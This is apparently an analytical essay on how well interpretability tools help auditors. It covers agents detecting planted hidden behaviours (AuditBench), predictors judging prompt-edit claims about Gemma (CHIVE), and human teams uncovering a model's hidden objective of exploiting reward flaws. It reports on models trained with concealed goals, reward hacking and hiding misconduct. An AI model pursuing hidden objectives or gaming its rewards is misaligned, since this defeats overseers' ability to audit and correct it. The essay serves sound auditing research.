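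No agent is described as knowing the right answer and failing to act on it, as Carla did. The scoring rule makes that unlikely because it doesn't penalize wrong guesses, so an agent can list anything it faintly suspects. In a real audit, though, a false accusation could delay a harmless model.

The ten guesses also make a success rate of 58% hard to interpret. Someone who knew the list of 14 behaviours could name any ten without examining any model and succeed 71% of the time. The agent didn't have the list, so 71% is the wrong baseline, and it's unclear what to use instead. An agent that listed ten common faults of chatbots would probably be right about some of the models. The comparison with the agent that could only chat avoids this problem, because both agents can make the same lucky guesses.

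There is also some doubt about how much of the gap is due to the agent. The language model that judged whether the tools' outputs contained evidence was told the hidden behaviour, and a clue can look obvious to someone who knows the answer but fit many other behaviours equally well. Sheshadri and colleagues instructed this judge to reject vague clues. They also ran a second test, in which a language model that wasn't told the behaviour read the outputs and made ten guesses. This test is a fairer measure of what the outputs contain. A stronger check on the judge would be to give it a wrong behaviour and see how often it still finds evidence.

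### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. Its system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), looks for oddities in a model's answers, then edits the prompt to find their cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When CHIVE renamed the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

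Karvonen and colleagues collected 1,294 claims from such experiments, each saying that a particular edit would change how often Gemma did something. For each claim, another language model, the predictor, read the conversation and reported the probability that the claim was true. It could also call one of three tools up to five times. The tools were an activation oracle, which answers questions about Gemma's internal activity; a natural-language autoencoder, which describes that activity in free-form text; and a sparse autoencoder, which lists the activity's features.

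The table shows how often the predictor gives a higher probability to a random true claim than to a random false one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

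No tool helped any predictor on this measure, which depends only on the order of the probabilities. A predictor that reports 35% and 25% scores the same as one that reports 63% and 10% for the same claims. The measure is therefore closer to a measure of extraction than of use, and the tools can't have failed merely because the predictors put their probabilities at the wrong level.

Two of the explanations from AuditBench don't account for this result either. The predictor didn't have to think of a hypothesis, because the claim stated one. Too little tool use wasn't the problem either, since allowing two or ten calls instead of five made no difference. On short conversations, Karvonen and colleagues also gave the predictor every description from the natural-language autoencoder at once, and that didn't help.

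That leaves two possibilities. The tools may have lacked useful information, or the predictors may have misused it.

### Missing information or misuse

Karvonen and colleagues looked for useful information in the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions. For 479 claims where the edit changed Gemma's behaviour, they had a language model check whether the descriptions the predictor had requested contained any statement that the edited detail caused the behaviour. It found such a statement for three claims (0.6%). Searching the descriptions of every word in the conversation raised this only to 1.2%.

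Weaker hints were more common, appearing for 47% of the true claims but also for 30% of the false ones, which shows how easily a judge with a hypothesis in mind can find support for it. The frequency of hints predicted which claims were true with a score of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for a predictor that read only the conversation. Adding hint frequency to that predictor raised its score by 0.001. The hints had some value alone but added almost nothing for someone who had read the conversation, just as the explanations gave people little information about book and beer reviews beyond what they had already noticed.

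This calculation could miss something because counting hints discards most of what the descriptions contain. Karvonen and colleagues treat it as exploratory, and it covers only one of the three tools.

Gemini's score fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the natural-language autoencoder, which is also clear evidence of misuse. Extra information never lowers an ideal user's score, so the autoencoder's descriptions must have overridden what Gemini had inferred from the conversation.

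The same tool did much less harm to Opus 4.8's overall accuracy, but it reversed 16% of the model's answers on true claims and 10% on false ones. More than four-fifths of the reversals were to "no effect". Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the two changes roughly cancelled out.

One published example suggests a reason for the shift. Gemma was given a tabloid headline saying that an actor "gave the crew more than expected", and it wrote a story about his gifts to charity. The predictor had to judge the claim that changing "crew" to "fans" would stop Gemma from writing about charity, which was true. The descriptions didn't connect the word "crew" with charity, and the predictor lowered the probability it gave the claim from 34% to 20%.

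But the descriptions state a cause in only about one case in a hundred even when the claim is true, so the lack of a stated cause should have lowered the 34% by less than one point. The absence of even a weaker hint would justify lowering it to about 28%, or by less if the hints mostly repeat what is in the conversation. If Opus 4.8 often treated a missing explanation as evidence against the claim, that would explain many of its reversals, but a few hand-picked examples can't show that it did.

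I think missing information explains most of the result for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and misuse explains the losses for Gemini. Researchers can't calculate the loss from either cause, because nobody knows how well an ideal user would do. The predictors could only read Gemma's internal activity, and some edits may have effects that no one could predict without trying them.

The tools may still be useful for finding planted traits. If researchers train a model to keep a word secret, that word may be active inside the model even though it appears nowhere in the conversation, and an investigator can look for this kind of anomaly. In CHIVE, by contrast, the cause is usually a detail of the prompt that the predictor can already see.

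Karvonen and colleagues write that Anthropic, in its safety reports for new models, often relies on inspection tools for questions where nobody can check the answer, such as whether a model knew it was hiding misconduct. Most of the case studies in these reports don't include a comparison with someone who read only the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar comparison on four published cases in which researchers had used a natural-language autoencoder to find the cause of strange behaviour. They gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour. Even without the autoencoder, each model named the cause within its first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts in every case.

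### People and their stand-ins

Sheshadri and colleagues describe an experiment from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) in which human teams investigated a model with the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in its training rewards. Three of the four teams discovered the objective. This shows that people can succeed at such a task, but with only four teams, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%. The result also doesn't show which tools helped the teams succeed.

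Agents are attractive because human audits are hard to repeat. Skilled auditors are scarce, and once they know the answer they can't investigate the same model again. An agent can start every run with no memory of earlier ones, which let Sheshadri and colleagues compare 13 configurations on 56 models.

When the intended user is an agent, the results apply directly, at least to agents like those tested. Sheshadri and colleagues expect agents to help audit new models before release, and suggest that the gap between tools and agents may narrow as agents improve.

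An agent's successes with a tool are better evidence about people than its failures. When sparse autoencoders helped the agent find a bias against AI regulation, the features must have contained a useful clue, which would also be available to a human investigator. When the agent fails, a person might still notice what it missed, because users differ in how much of the information in a tool's output they extract and apply.

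That share varies widely even among language models. With the same natural-language autoencoder, Gemini lost 0.139 and GPT-5.5 lost only 0.007, so testing just one of them would have been a poor guide to how the other would respond. There is little reason to expect either model to match people more closely, since a language model's predictions often differed from people's in the study by Hong and Roth.

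Agents also use these tools in ways that people couldn't. A predictor in CHIVE could make five requests for the 15 most active features at 32 places in the conversation, and so receive up to 2,400 labels for a single question. A human auditor would need a much shorter display, and would probably skim it. In the toxic-training audit, Qwen3-14B had the advantage of having written the feature labels itself, while a person would have to interpret someone else's wording.

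Researchers could test substituting agents for people on a small scale by giving both the same cases. With the AuditBench models, they could give each investigator the list of 14 behaviours and ask for the probability of each one, before and after showing a tool's output. Everyone would start from a known prior of one in 14 for each behaviour, and nobody would have to think of the right hypothesis unaided. If the output made the agents' probabilities more accurate but not the people's, it would contain useful information in a form that people can't yet use.
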